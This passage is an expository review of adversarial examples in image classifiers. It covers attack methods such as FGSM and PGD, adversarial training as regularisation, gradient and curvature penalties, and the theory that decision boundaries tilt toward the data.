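# Adversarial training as regularisation, and whether it moves the decision boundary away from the data

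## Adversarial examples, decision boundaries and adversarial training

Adversarial training makes machine-learning models harder to fool by altering each training input to raise the model's error, then adjusting the model to reduce that error. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each image one label from a fixed list. Researchers often describe the method as a form of regularisation, meaning an extra pressure in training that favours some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Whether this pressure addresses the reason models can be fooled depends on what that reason is, and researchers have disagreed about it for more than a decade.

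### The puzzle

A modern image classifier is a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. For each labelled training image, a loss function measures how far the network's output is from the correct label, and gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the average loss. Researchers then test the network on images not used in training. Networks were already doing very well on such tests in the early 2010s.

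In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues kept a network's weights fixed and searched for a small change to the image that would make the output wrong. (Notes to *lecture 11* of an MIT course also describe an attack as optimising the input while the weights stay fixed.) The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) credits them with the first demonstration that imperceptible changes can fool deep networks. In its illustration, AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, labels a dog an ostrich after a change too faint to see. The altered picture is an adversarial example, which is an input changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong although a person would still give the original answer.

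Such failures are easy to produce. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attacked a network that misclassified only about 1% of ordinary test images from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. It misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, describe an "adversarial examples paradox" in which the classes appear to be well separated and yet to intersect everywhere, since every image is a small step away from an image of another class.

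The step has to be in a specific direction, because random changes of the same size do little. A linear classifier shows why. It multiplies each of the n input values by a weight, adds up the products and decides by the sign of the total. Suppose every weight has magnitude m and an attacker may shift each input value by ε. If each shift follows the sign of its weight, the effects add up and the total moves by εmn. If the signs are random, most of the effects cancel and the total typically moves by about εm√n. For an image of 3,072 values, the attacker's change therefore moves the total about 55 times as far as noise of the same size. Training on noise is therefore a weak defence. When Goodfellow and colleagues added random shifts of ±ε to the training digits, the resulting network still misclassified 86.2% of the attacked digits.

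Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might resemble the rational numbers, so sparse that a random test never hits one, yet present arbitrarily close to every point. Tanay and Griffin showed that this idea is coherent by constructing a classifier that labels positive irrationals and negative rationals as positive, and all other numbers as negative. A number drawn at random is almost surely irrational, so the classifier is right on practically every test, yet it makes errors arbitrarily close to any test number. This example doesn't explain why a neural network would learn such a function, and measurements provide evidence against it. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image step by step along an attack direction, they found broad, continuous stretches of wrong answers rather than isolated points. The errors form a large region whose boundary is a short distance from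 the original image.

### Boundaries, margins and budgets

That edge is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which a classifier switches from one class to another. The term is geometric. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers (three colour values per pixel), so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and a classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each label. The distance from an image to the boundary is its margin. For a linear classifier with weight vector w and offset b, the score is w·x + b, the boundary is the set where the score equals zero, and the ordinary straight-line margin is

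$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\lVert w\rVert_2}.$$

A network's boundary is curved and has no such formula, but replacing w with the input gradient in the same expression gives an approximation. The input gradient is the derivative of the score (or the loss) with respect to the input, and it shows how sensitive the network is to each pixel value.

Natural images lie in a thin, lower-dimensional region of pixel space called the data manifold. Almost any point chosen at random looks like television static, but the classifier still assigns it a label. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of pure noise to a network trained to recognise digits, and for 98.35% of them it gave one digit a probability above 50%. The training data barely constrain the decision boundary outside the manifold, so it can run very close to the natural images and still separate them correctly.

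A norm measures the size of a change to an image. Four are in common use: L0 counts the pixels that differ, L1 adds up the absolute changes, L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make in the stated norm. A correctly classified image is safe from changes within the budget if its margin, in the same norm, is larger than ε.

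The most common budget in this literature is 8/255 in L∞ on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each of an image's 3,072 values by at most 8, about 3% of the range. If pixel values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, changing all of them by the full amount gives an L2 length of 1.74. Turning a single black pixel white gives almost the same L2 length, 1.73, but its L∞ size is about 32 times the budget.

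The choice of norm therefore matters. Goodfellow and colleagues justified L∞ by the precision of digital images. Because an 8-bit file discards anything below 1/255 of the range, no sensible classifier should respond to smaller differences. A budget of 8/255 is eight times that step and needs another justification, usually that people hardly notice the change. Tanay and Griffin use L2 instead. They call L∞ "a reasonable but arbitrary choice" because it gives the same size to a change in one corner pixel and to that change repeated across the whole picture. The budget also has an upper limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who can shift every value by more than half the range can turn any picture uniformly grey, which makes correct classification impossible.

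### Adversarial training as two nested problems

Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed that adding adversarial examples to the training set improves robustness, but their search method was too slow to repeat throughout training. Mądry and colleagues gave the idea the form that has since become standard. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss L over images x and labels y. Adversarial training puts a second optimisation inside the first:

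$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The inner problem, the attack, is to find the change δ within the budget that maximises the loss while the weights are fixed. The outer problem, training, is to find weights that make this maximum loss low. In practice the two alternate. For each batch, the procedure finds a perturbation for every image, keeps the original labels, and takes one gradient step on the weights using the perturbed images. Adversarial training differs from adding a fixed set of altered images to the data because the attack is run again for each batch against the updated weights.

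No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It computes the input gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point within the budget and takes several smaller steps of the same kind. It recomputes the gradient at each step and moves the result back into the permitted region whenever it leaves. For CIFAR-10, they trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the 0–255 scale.

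The extra steps matter. Under a large perturbation budget, networks trained on FGSM examples learned to handle the narrow set of inputs that FGSM produces but showed no robustness against PGD. PGD itself seems hard to improve on with gradients alone. When Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several images, the runs ended at many different points with very similar losses. This is evidence only about gradient-based attacks, and they concede that isolated points with much higher loss may exist. For the outer step, Danskin's theorem guarantees that the gradient at the worst-case input is a correct direction for improving the weights, but it assumes a smooth loss and an exact inner solution, and neither holds here. The worst-case loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

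Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after the strongest available attack within the budget. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, against 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. Only the 45.8% counts as robust accuracy, and it is an upper limit, since a better attack could lower it further.

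### Regularisation and the verdict of 2018

A network with more weights than it needs can fit the same training images in countless ways, and some of these do badly on new images. A regulariser is anything added to training that tips the choice among them. The textbook case is weight decay, which adds a penalty on large weights to the average training loss R:

$$R(w)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_2^2.$$

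The number λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. When λ is close to zero, the weights can grow as large as fitting the training data requires. A high λ keeps the weights smaller but leaves a few errors on the training set. In each step of gradient descent, the penalty shrinks every weight by a small fraction of itself, which is why it is called weight decay.

Adversarial training can have a similar effect. Goodfellow and colleagues took a digit network so large that it overfitted slightly, with a 1.14% error rate on clean test images, and trained it on an equal mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM examples. The error rate fell to 0.78% on average. They called the procedure "an effective regularizer", using the word in its usual sense of something that improves results on new data. Adversarial training does not always improve them, and it lowered clean accuracy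 by almost eight points in the CIFAR-10 results. In both cases, it is a regularizer in the weaker sense that it favours some solutions over others.

By 2018 this description was familiar enough that *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (Tanay and Griffin, 2018) used it in passing, calling adversarial training "a new regularization technique penalising adversarial directions". An adversarial direction is the direction in which changing an input raises the loss fastest under a given norm. The article's interactive edition identifies it with the network's input gradient, which is correct for L2; for L∞ it is the sign of the gradient, as in FGSM. Immediately after describing adversarial training, the article adds, "Unfortunately, the problem remains largely unresolved". It cites two references from 2017. In one of them, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that attackers could bypass ten methods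 of detecting adversarial examples, but detection is a different kind of defence. The best results for adversarial training supported the same conclusion, as Mądry and colleagues had called their own CIFAR-10 robustness "still far from satisfactory".

Tanay and Griffin then turned from adversarial training to linear classifiers and weight decay. They did, however, attribute adversarial examples to cases where "the classification boundary lies close to the data manifold". Together with the remark about regularisation, this raises the question of whether penalising adversarial directions moves the boundary away from the manifold. The training objective has no term for the manifold. It covers only a finite set of images and a small box of permitted changes around each, so a boundary could satisfy it by bending around the boxes while staying close to the data everywhere else. A sketch by Mądry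 and colleagues illustrates how this might look. A straight line separates two groups of points but cuts through the squares drawn around them, and only a much more winding line avoids every square. Consistent with the sketch, their small networks failed under PGD training and gave every image the same label, although ordinary training of the same networks worked.

Three explanations of adversarial examples imply different remedies. The first, which goes back to Goodfellow and colleagues, is that networks are too sensitive because many tiny changes to the input add up in a nearly linear function. Adversarial training penalises exactly this sensitivity. The second, from Tanay and Griffin, is that the decision boundary tilts towards the data as the classifier overfits, so a remedy has to move it away. The third is that networks rely on patterns that really do predict the label but that a small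 change can reverse. The boundary's closeness to the data is then a symptom, and it will persist for as long as training rewards the use of those patterns.

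## The view that adversarial training penalises sensitivity

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are too sensitive, partly from their results with adversarial training. Other researchers have since written the penalty on sensitivity as a formula and trained networks with it instead of with adversarial examples. Comparing those networks with adversarially trained ones gives a rough measure of how much of the effect of adversarial training the penalty accounts for.

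### The linear explanation

Researchers initially attributed adversarial examples to overfitting and the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are too linear. Most modern networks are built from functions that behave linearly over long stretches, because such functions are easy to train. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), for example, passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Within one of these stretches, a deep network behaves like a linear classifier, so the same attack works on it.

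The attack also works on linear models, so nonlinearity is not needed to explain it. A logistic regression (a linear classifier that turns its score into a probability) trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% when the attack shifted each pixel by a quarter of its range. In a deep network, the scores for the ten digits changed in conspicuously straight segments as the image moved along the attack direction.

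The linear explanation also accounts for why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another network trained on different images, and why the two often agree on the wrong label. If both networks resemble the linear classifier that such data would produce, their weights point in similar directions and the same change fools both. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving adversarial examples made for a deep network to two shallow models: a linear model and a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point. When both the deep network and the shallow model were wrong, the linear model gave the deep network's wrong label 84.6% of the time and the radial basis function network did so 54.3% of the time. Linearity therefore explains much of the agreement but, as they conceded, not all of it. Tanay and Griffin dispute that linearity explains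 the vulnerability itself.

On this account, larger images should make classifiers more vulnerable. Under the simple formula εmn, with n inputs and weights of average size m, doubling the number of inputs would double the attacker's effect if m stayed fixed. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) pointed out that m shrinks as n grows, because engineers give a unit with more inputs smaller starting weights, of typical size 1/√n, to keep its output in a steady range. The effect therefore grows as √n. They proved that this holds for most common architectures at the start of training, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. Going from 32-by-32 to 224-by-224 colour images multiplies the number of inputs by 49 and the attacker's effect by 7.

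Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also reported that the dependence on image size persists after both ordinary and adversarial training, and fades only under stronger regularisation. Because neighbouring pixels are more alike in a higher-resolution photograph, and the extra resolution should make objects easier to recognise, they attributed the problem to the classifiers rather than the images. They also found that continuing to train a network after its training loss had reached its minimum could still improve test accuracy, but the last few points of accuracy came with much larger input gradients and much less robustness.

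The final evidence came from training experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, whose networks already used dropout, a regulariser that switches off random units during training. Adversarial training still lowered the clean error of a network with 240 units per layer from 0.94% to 0.84%, and the reduction was larger in a bigger network. In the bigger network, error under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though average confidence in the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Examples made against an ordinarily trained network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than examples made against the adversarially trained network itself. An attacker who knows the network should do better than one who doesn't, so this was an early hint that a single gradient step did not find the worst case.

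### From the attack to a penalty

For a linear classifier the penalty follows exactly. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and let s = y(w·x + b), which is positive when the classifier is right. Logistic regression has the loss log(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is large when s is very negative and close to zero when s is large. An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε lowers s as far as possible by moving each input value by ε against the sign of its weight, with the direction reversed for y = −1. Each input then contributes a loss of ε|wᵢ| to the score, and these add up to ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The worst-case loss is

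$$\log\!\Big(1+\exp\big(\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1-y(w\cdot x+b)\big)\Big).$$

(The version printed in the 2014 paper has the wrong sign for y = −1.) L1 regularisation, a relative of weight decay, adds ‖w‖₁ to the loss as a separate term, whereas adversarial training puts it inside the loss function, where its effect depends on the score.

A deep network has no single weight vector, but for a small change δ its loss is nearly linear, and the input gradient g takes the place of the weights:

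$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+g\cdot\delta .$$

The attacker wants the largest possible g·δ within the budget. For a budget of size 1, this maximum is by definition the dual norm of g:

$$\lVert g\rVert_{*}=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le 1} g\cdot\delta .$$

A gradient with two components, (3, −4), shows how it depends on the budget. If the attacker may change each input by up to 1 (L∞), the best change is (1, −1), which raises the loss by 3 + 4 = 7. If the change may have Euclidean length 1 (L2), the best choice points along the gradient and gains √(9 + 16) = 5. If the absolute changes may add up to 1 (L1), the attacker spends everything on the second input and gains 4. The dual of L∞ is therefore L1, L2 is its own dual, and the dual of L1 is L∞. In general the dual of the norm Lp is Lq, with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The worst-case loss is then approximately

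$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\;\approx\;L(x)+\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_xL(x)\rVert_q .$$

To first order, adversarial training adds a penalty of strength ε, the attack budget, on the size of the input gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues stated this as a proposition for training on an equal mixture of clean and attacked images, where the strength is ε/2 because only half of the loss comes from attacked images. With an L2 budget, the penalty is the same as one that Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve results on new data.

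For random noise, the first-order term averages to zero, so only weaker, second-order effects remain. Christopher Bishop showed in 1995 that training with such noise amounts to Tikhonov regularisation, a classical form of smoothing.

### A worked example

In a logistic regression on 784-pixel digit images where every weight has magnitude 0.01, the absolute weights sum to 7.84. With ε = 0.1, the attacker can therefore lower the score by 0.784. The first-order penalty is 0.784 times the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. The table compares the resulting approximation with the exact worst case and with an L1 penalty whose coefficient is ε.

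| Score before the attack | Clean loss | Clean loss plus first-order penalty | Exact worst-case loss | Clean loss plus L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (confidently wrong) | 5.007 | 5.785 | 5.787 | 5.791 |
| 0.5 (barely right) | 0.474 | 0.770 | 0.845 | 1.258 |
| 5 (confidently right) | 0.0067 | 0.0120 | 0.0146 | 0.791 |

The three methods agree on the confidently wrong image. On the confidently right one, the attack adds only 0.008 to the loss, while the L1 penalty still adds 0.784. The pressure from adversarial training fades once the model classifies an image correctly by a wide margin, but the pressure from L1 regularisation remains. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this difference in practice when they trained their digit network successfully on attacks with ε = 0.25. When they instead applied an L1 penalty to the first layer, even a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of that, left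 the network with more than 5% error on its training set. Smaller coefficients allowed it to train but brought no benefit.

Part of the difference comes from having many classes. An L1 penalty penalises the weights of every class as if the attacker could exploit them all at once, but no single change to the input lines up with all of them. However, the comparison does not test the gradient penalty, because a penalty on first-layer weights leaves out the effect of the later layers.

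The middle row shows a weakness of the first-order formula. It gives a loss of 0.770 when the true figure is 0.845, because the logistic loss curves upwards and a straight line drawn at the starting point runs below it. The error is small here, but it can be much larger. Multiplying all the weights and the offset by 20 does not move the decision boundary, so the image is exactly as easy to attack as before. But its score is now 10, and the loss around that score is almost flat, so the first-order formula gives a worst-case loss of less than 0.001. The attacker can lower the score by 15.68, to −5.68, which makes the true worst-case loss 5.68.

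A model can thus satisfy a gradient penalty by becoming very confident, without becoming any more robust. This kind of failure is called gradient masking, where the gradient at the image is almost useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples remain close by. Training on the exact worst case does not reward gradient masking.

### Penalising the gradient without an attack

If the first-order formula captured adversarial training completely, training on the formula would produce equally robust networks. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, tried this on a large scale by adding the squared dual norm of the input gradient to the ordinary loss. The square comes from a softer version of the attack, in which the attacker may make a change of any size but incurs a penalty that grows with the square of that size.

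They also worked out what a small gradient does and does not guarantee. Choose a loss ℓ that reaches zero exactly when the label changes, and is negative while the classification is right. Let ω(ε) be the largest error that the straight-line approximation makes anywhere within the budget. An image is then safe from every change up to size ε if

$$\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla\ell(x)\rVert_{*}+\omega(\varepsilon)\;\le\;-\ell(x).$$

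A small gradient helps only if the classifier also scores the correct label well above the others and the loss doesn't curve sharply nearby. The penalty directly reduces only the gradient. For a real network, ω can only be estimated, so the resulting guarantees are approximate.

Computing the penalty exactly is slow, because training needs the derivative of a derivative. Finlay and Oberman approximated it by taking a small step along the gradient and measuring how much the loss changed. Training took 5 hours, compared with about 11 or 12 for adversarial training. They then attacked 1,000 test images with four methods, one of which used no gradients, and kept the most successful attack on each image, which is a reasonable guard against gradient masking. The network misclassified 58.7% of the CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255, compared with 98.9% for an undefended network, so the penalty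 did make the network more robust.

### Penalising curvature

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues studied the curvature of the loss, which a gradient penalty leaves out. They took an ordinarily trained network and trained it further on adversarial examples for 20 passes through CIFAR-10. The curvature they measured around 100 test images dropped sharply.

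Comparing attacks at a budget of 4/255 showed the same change. The original network had 38.0% accuracy under the single-step FGSM but only 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. After the extra training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. If a loss is linear within the budget, one step finds the worst case and further steps add nothing. By this test, the original network's loss was far from linear, even at half the usual budget, while the adversarially trained network's loss was nearly linear.

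This finding contradicts the linear explanation less than it seems to, because slope and curvature are different properties. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues presented it as a contradiction, since it suggests that linearity near the data is good for robustness. But the 2014 argument was about linear functions with steep slopes, which are easy to attack, whereas those with gentle slopes are hard to attack. Upward curvature makes a function easier to attack at any given slope. Suppose that the loss has a slope of 1 at the image and must rise by 1 to change the label. With no curvature, the attacker has to travel a distance of 1. With a curvature of 4, the loss rises by r + 2r² over a distance r, so the label changes at r = 0.5, even though the gradient at the image is the same. The measurements do undermine the claim that a single linear approximation describes most of an ordinary network's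 vulnerability.

The CURE method penalises curvature directly, to test whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it. It takes a small step from each image along the sign of the gradient, computes the gradient again and penalises the squared difference between the two gradients. The network never trains on an attacked image. Its accuracy held up under longer attacks (41.1% after 100 steps for the larger of two networks, against 41.4% after 20), and an attack that didn't use gradients was no more effective, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the result.

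### How close the penalties come

The table compares each penalty with adversarial training in the same study. The studies used different networks and attacks, so the results are comparable only within a study.

| Study and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finlay and Oberman, ResNeXt-34 | Gradient penalty | 91.0% | 41.3% |
| | Adversarial, ε = 2/255 | 93.8% | 46.1% |
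| | Adversarial, ε = 8/255 | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Curvature penalty | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| | Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, WideResNet | Curvature penalty | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Both papers describe their penalty as competitive with adversarial training, which overstates how well it did. Finlay and Oberman put the gap at about 5%. That fits the network adversarially trained at the smaller budget of 2/255, but the one trained at 8/255 was 12.7 points better than the penalty. The network trained at 2/255 was better on both clean accuracy and robustness, so the gap can't be explained by the gradient penalty giving up robustness to keep clean accuracy. When the attacker's budget was 2/255, that network was only 1.7 points better, as one would expect, since the first-order formula should do best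 at small budgets.

An undefended network has almost no robust accuracy at 8/255. Relative to that baseline, the gradient penalty achieves about three quarters of the gain from adversarial training, and the curvature penalty achieves between 83% and 90%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from making the loss flatter and straighter around the data. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that their curvature penalty may fall short because of higher-order effects that neither slope nor curvature captures, or because of a poor choice of settings. They also applied the penalty for only 20 passes to a network that had already finished ordinary training, so a longer run might have closed some of the gap.

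Finlay and Oberman reported that the gradient penalty beat adversarial training for changes measured in L2. The average distance to the nearest adversarial example was 0.81 with the penalty and 0.74 with adversarial training. However, they had trained the penalised network for L2 and the other for L∞, which weakens this evidence. The penalised network also misclassified more clean images, 20.3% against 16.3%.

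### A penalty that repeats the attack's own steps

A different formula comes much closer. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, considered all of a network's output scores together. The Jacobian J is the table of derivatives of every score with respect to every input value, so a small change v in the input changes the scores by approximately Jv. The operator norm is the largest change in the scores that an input change of size 1 can produce:

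$$\lVert J(x)\rVert_{p,q}=\max_{\lVert v\rVert_p=1}\lVert J(x)\,v\rVert_q .$$

When both norms are L2, the power method finds the most damaging direction. It starts from a random v, computes how v changes the scores, carries that change back through the network to the input, rescales the result and repeats. Each round turns v further towards the direction that the network amplifies most. PGD does nearly the same thing, since each of its steps is also a forward pass and a backward pass.

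Roth and colleagues proved that adversarial training is exactly equivalent to penalising sensitivity under three conditions. The perturbation budget must be so small that no ReLU switches on or off within it. The attack must take infinitely large steps, so that every step lands on the edge of the budget. The attacker must also try to change the scores as much as possible, instead of raising the usual classification loss. Standard adversarial training uses finite steps, the classification loss and budgets large enough to switch some ReLUs, so the theorem does not strictly cover it.

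In their experiments, the match was nevertheless close. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with the operator-norm penalty, chose its strength so that clean accuracy was about the same as after adversarial training (84.6% and 83.6% for their main network), and plotted accuracy against attack size. The two curves nearly coincided, as they did for a larger network. An older penalty, which limits each layer's amplification separately and ignores the data, gave almost no protection for the same loss of clean accuracy. They mainly used a 10-step attack for the plots, but report that longer attacks led to the same conclusions.

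Their analysis also offers a reason why the plain gradient penalty falls short. The gradient of the loss comes from a single backward pass, which starts from a combination of scores set by the loss. In general, this is not the combination that the attacker can move furthest. An attack with several steps corrects its direction as it goes, and can find a weakness that the first gradient does not point to.

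The operator-norm penalty, which closely matches adversarial training, needs as many forward and backward passes as the attack and takes about as long to train. The version that Roth and colleagues found most stable penalises the difference between the network's scores at the image and its scores at a point a full budget away, in the worst direction found, which is very nearly adversarial training. The result supports calling adversarial training a regulariser, but the penalty already contains most of the attack. Penalties that need less computation are based only on the immediate surroundings of each image, and they match adversarial training less closely.

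Roth and colleagues measured how far each network departed from its linear approximation as the input moved away from a test image. Ordinary networks departed quickly, while those trained with attacks or with the operator-norm penalty stayed close to linear up to the budget used in training. The linear formula therefore describes the finished network well because adversarial training has made the network nearly linear within that budget. Early in training, when the loss is still curved within the budget, the attack and the formula can change the weights in different directions.

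Both methods enlarged the regions around test images in which no ReLU switches on or off, but they had no effect around random points in pixel space, away from natural images.

### Limits and newer theory

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) gives a measure of how local the approximation is. It computes the attack directions directly from a linearised form of the network and uses them to build a regulariser. On MNIST, this took about as much computation as 2.8 steps of PGD. The regulariser matched 3-step adversarial training up to a relative budget of 0.02 and 40-step training up to 0.012, where the relative budget is the L2 length of the change divided by the L2 length of the image. Beyond those budgets it performed worse.

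For comparison, if a photograph's pixel values are typically half the range, shifting all of them by 8/255 is a relative change of about 0.06, three to five times as large. The figures come from different data, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the standard CIFAR-10 budget is too large for a linear formula to replace the attack. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) compares L2 adversarial training with a regularised counterpart over the course of training, and derives a bound on how far they diverge.

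A second line of theory drops the linear approximation and describes the penalty in terms of the decision boundary. Suppose that training counted errors instead of using a smooth loss. An attack turns a correct answer into an error exactly when the image lies within ε of the boundary. The error rate under attack is therefore the clean error rate plus the probability that an image is correctly classified but lies within ε of the boundary. For small ε, this probability is roughly proportional to the length of the boundary that passes through data. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) builds on an earlier result of this kind for two classes, which connects adversarial training to a regulariser based on a "nonlocal notion of length of the decision boundary". The length is nonlocal because it depends on points up to ε away.

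In this form, the penalty falls when the boundary gets shorter or moves to where there are fewer images. Up to a distance of ε, lowering sensitivity is equivalent to moving the boundary further from the data. An image just over ε from the boundary adds nothing to the penalty, even if ε is small.

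## The view that the boundary lies too close to the data

Tanay and Griffin attribute the network's sensitivity to the position of its decision boundary. They argue that a classifier can label almost every image correctly even when its boundary lies very close to the data, and that overfitting can cause this. If so, adversarial examples are an ordinary fault of training that stronger regularisation might correct.

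### Objections to the linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that an attacker's effect on a linear classifier's score, εmn, grows with the number of inputs n. Tanay and Griffin replied in 2016 that the score is also a sum of n products, so it grows just as fast if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. The ratio of the attacker's effect to the score therefore stays constant.

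They tested this on handwritten 3s and 7s at two sizes, the original 28 by 28 pixels and 200 by 200 pixels, enlarged by interpolation. They added slight noise to both sets and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on each, which selects the flat boundary with the widest margin. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took a change of L2 length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly over the pixels, that is about 0.16 of the range per pixel in both cases, so having 51 times as many inputs gave the attacker no advantage.

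This result is compatible with the finding by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues that vulnerability grows as √n, because the two rest on different assumptions. Interpolation makes neighbouring pixels nearly identical, and the SVM's weights on the enlarged digits were just as smooth. The products of weights and pixels therefore add up across whole patches, and the score grows in proportion to n. In a network with random starting weights, most of these products cancel, so the score grows only as √n, more slowly than the change an attacker can make to it. The digit experiment refutes the claim that high dimension alone is enough to cause vulnerability, but it doesn't show that dimension is harmless in deep networks.

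Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. An SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class separated new images perfectly. Its weights were near zero on the noisy half and nearly equal on the plain half, so the most efficient attack brightens or darkens the plain half evenly. At the boundary that half is mid-grey, which a person would also place between the two classes, and past the boundary the image really does belong to the other class. The classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, yet no small change fools it. Tanay and Griffin concede that the problem is very artificial, but a single counterexample refutes the claim that linear behaviour in high dimensions always causes adversarial examples.

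Their last objection concerns the main evidence from linear models, the attack that raised logistic regression's error on 3s and 7s to 99%. That attack changed the images visibly, and the change resembled the average 3 minus the average 7, which is roughly what a person would alter. The changes that fool deep networks on photographs, however, are invisible and look like noise. The linear model's failure is therefore weak evidence about why deep networks fail.

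### How a boundary can tilt without losing accuracy

A two-dimensional example shows how a boundary can separate two classes and still lie close to the data. Suppose that images vary widely along a horizontal axis, with one class on the left and the other on the right, but hardly vary along a vertical axis. The data then form a thin horizontal strip. An upright boundary crosses the strip between the classes and is far from most images. If the boundary rotates about the crossing point until it is almost parallel to the strip, every image stays on its original side, so accuracy does not change. But the boundary now lies just above one class and just below the other, and a short vertical step takes any image across it. In thousands of dimensions, random noise almost never points in the direction of such a step.

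Tanay and Griffin measured the rotation relative to the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class whose average image is closer. This classifier's boundary is perpendicular to the line joining the two average images, i and j. The tilting angle θ of any other linear classifier is the angle between its weight vector w and that line.

The mean distance from the images to the boundary depends only on θ and the distance between the two averages. Let ŵ be the weight vector scaled to length 1 and b′ the offset scaled by the same factor, so that ŵ·x + b′ is the signed distance from image x to the boundary, positive on the side of class J. Images in class J have an average signed distance of ŵ·j + b′. For class I the sign flips, giving −(ŵ·i + b′). If the classes are the same size, the overall mean is half the sum of the two, and the offset cancels:

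$$d=\tfrac12\,\hat w\cdot(j-i)=\tfrac12\,\lVert j-i\rVert\cos\theta .$$

Distances for misclassified images count as negative. If the averages are 10 units apart, the mean distance to the boundary is 5 with no tilt, 2.5 at a tilt of 60° and 0.44 at 85°.

How many images change sides as the boundary tilts depends on how much the data vary in the direction of the tilt. For normally distributed data with variance v in that direction and u in the direction across the boundary, Tanay and Griffin derived the share that a tilt from angle α to angle β reclassifies:

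$$\frac1\pi\left[\arctan\!\big(\sqrt{v/u}\,\tan\beta\big)-\arctan\!\big(\sqrt{v/u}\,\tan\alpha\big)\right].$$

They took v to be a millionth of u and tilted the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle, which changed the class of only 0.2% of the points. If the flat direction is perpendicular to the line between the averages and the boundary has no other tilt, the same rotation cuts the mean distance to about a sixth of what it was. By the same formulas, tilting the boundary to 99% of a right angle instead would reclassify 2% of the points and cut the distance to about a sixty-third. The calculation also centres the data on the boundary, where points are most likely to change sides, so even fewer would change class if the classes were well separated.

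### Which adversarial examples come from overfitting

A boundary can tilt for good reasons, because the nearest centroid classifier is rarely the most accurate one. Tanay and Griffin therefore sorted adversarial examples by the classifier they affect:

- Type 0 affects the nearest centroid classifier itself. Its boundary is as far from the data on average as a flat boundary can be.
- Type 1 affects classifiers that tilt no further than the most accurate linear classifier does. The vulnerability is the price of better accuracy.
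- Type 2 affects classifiers that tilt further than that. Another boundary would be at least as accurate and less vulnerable.

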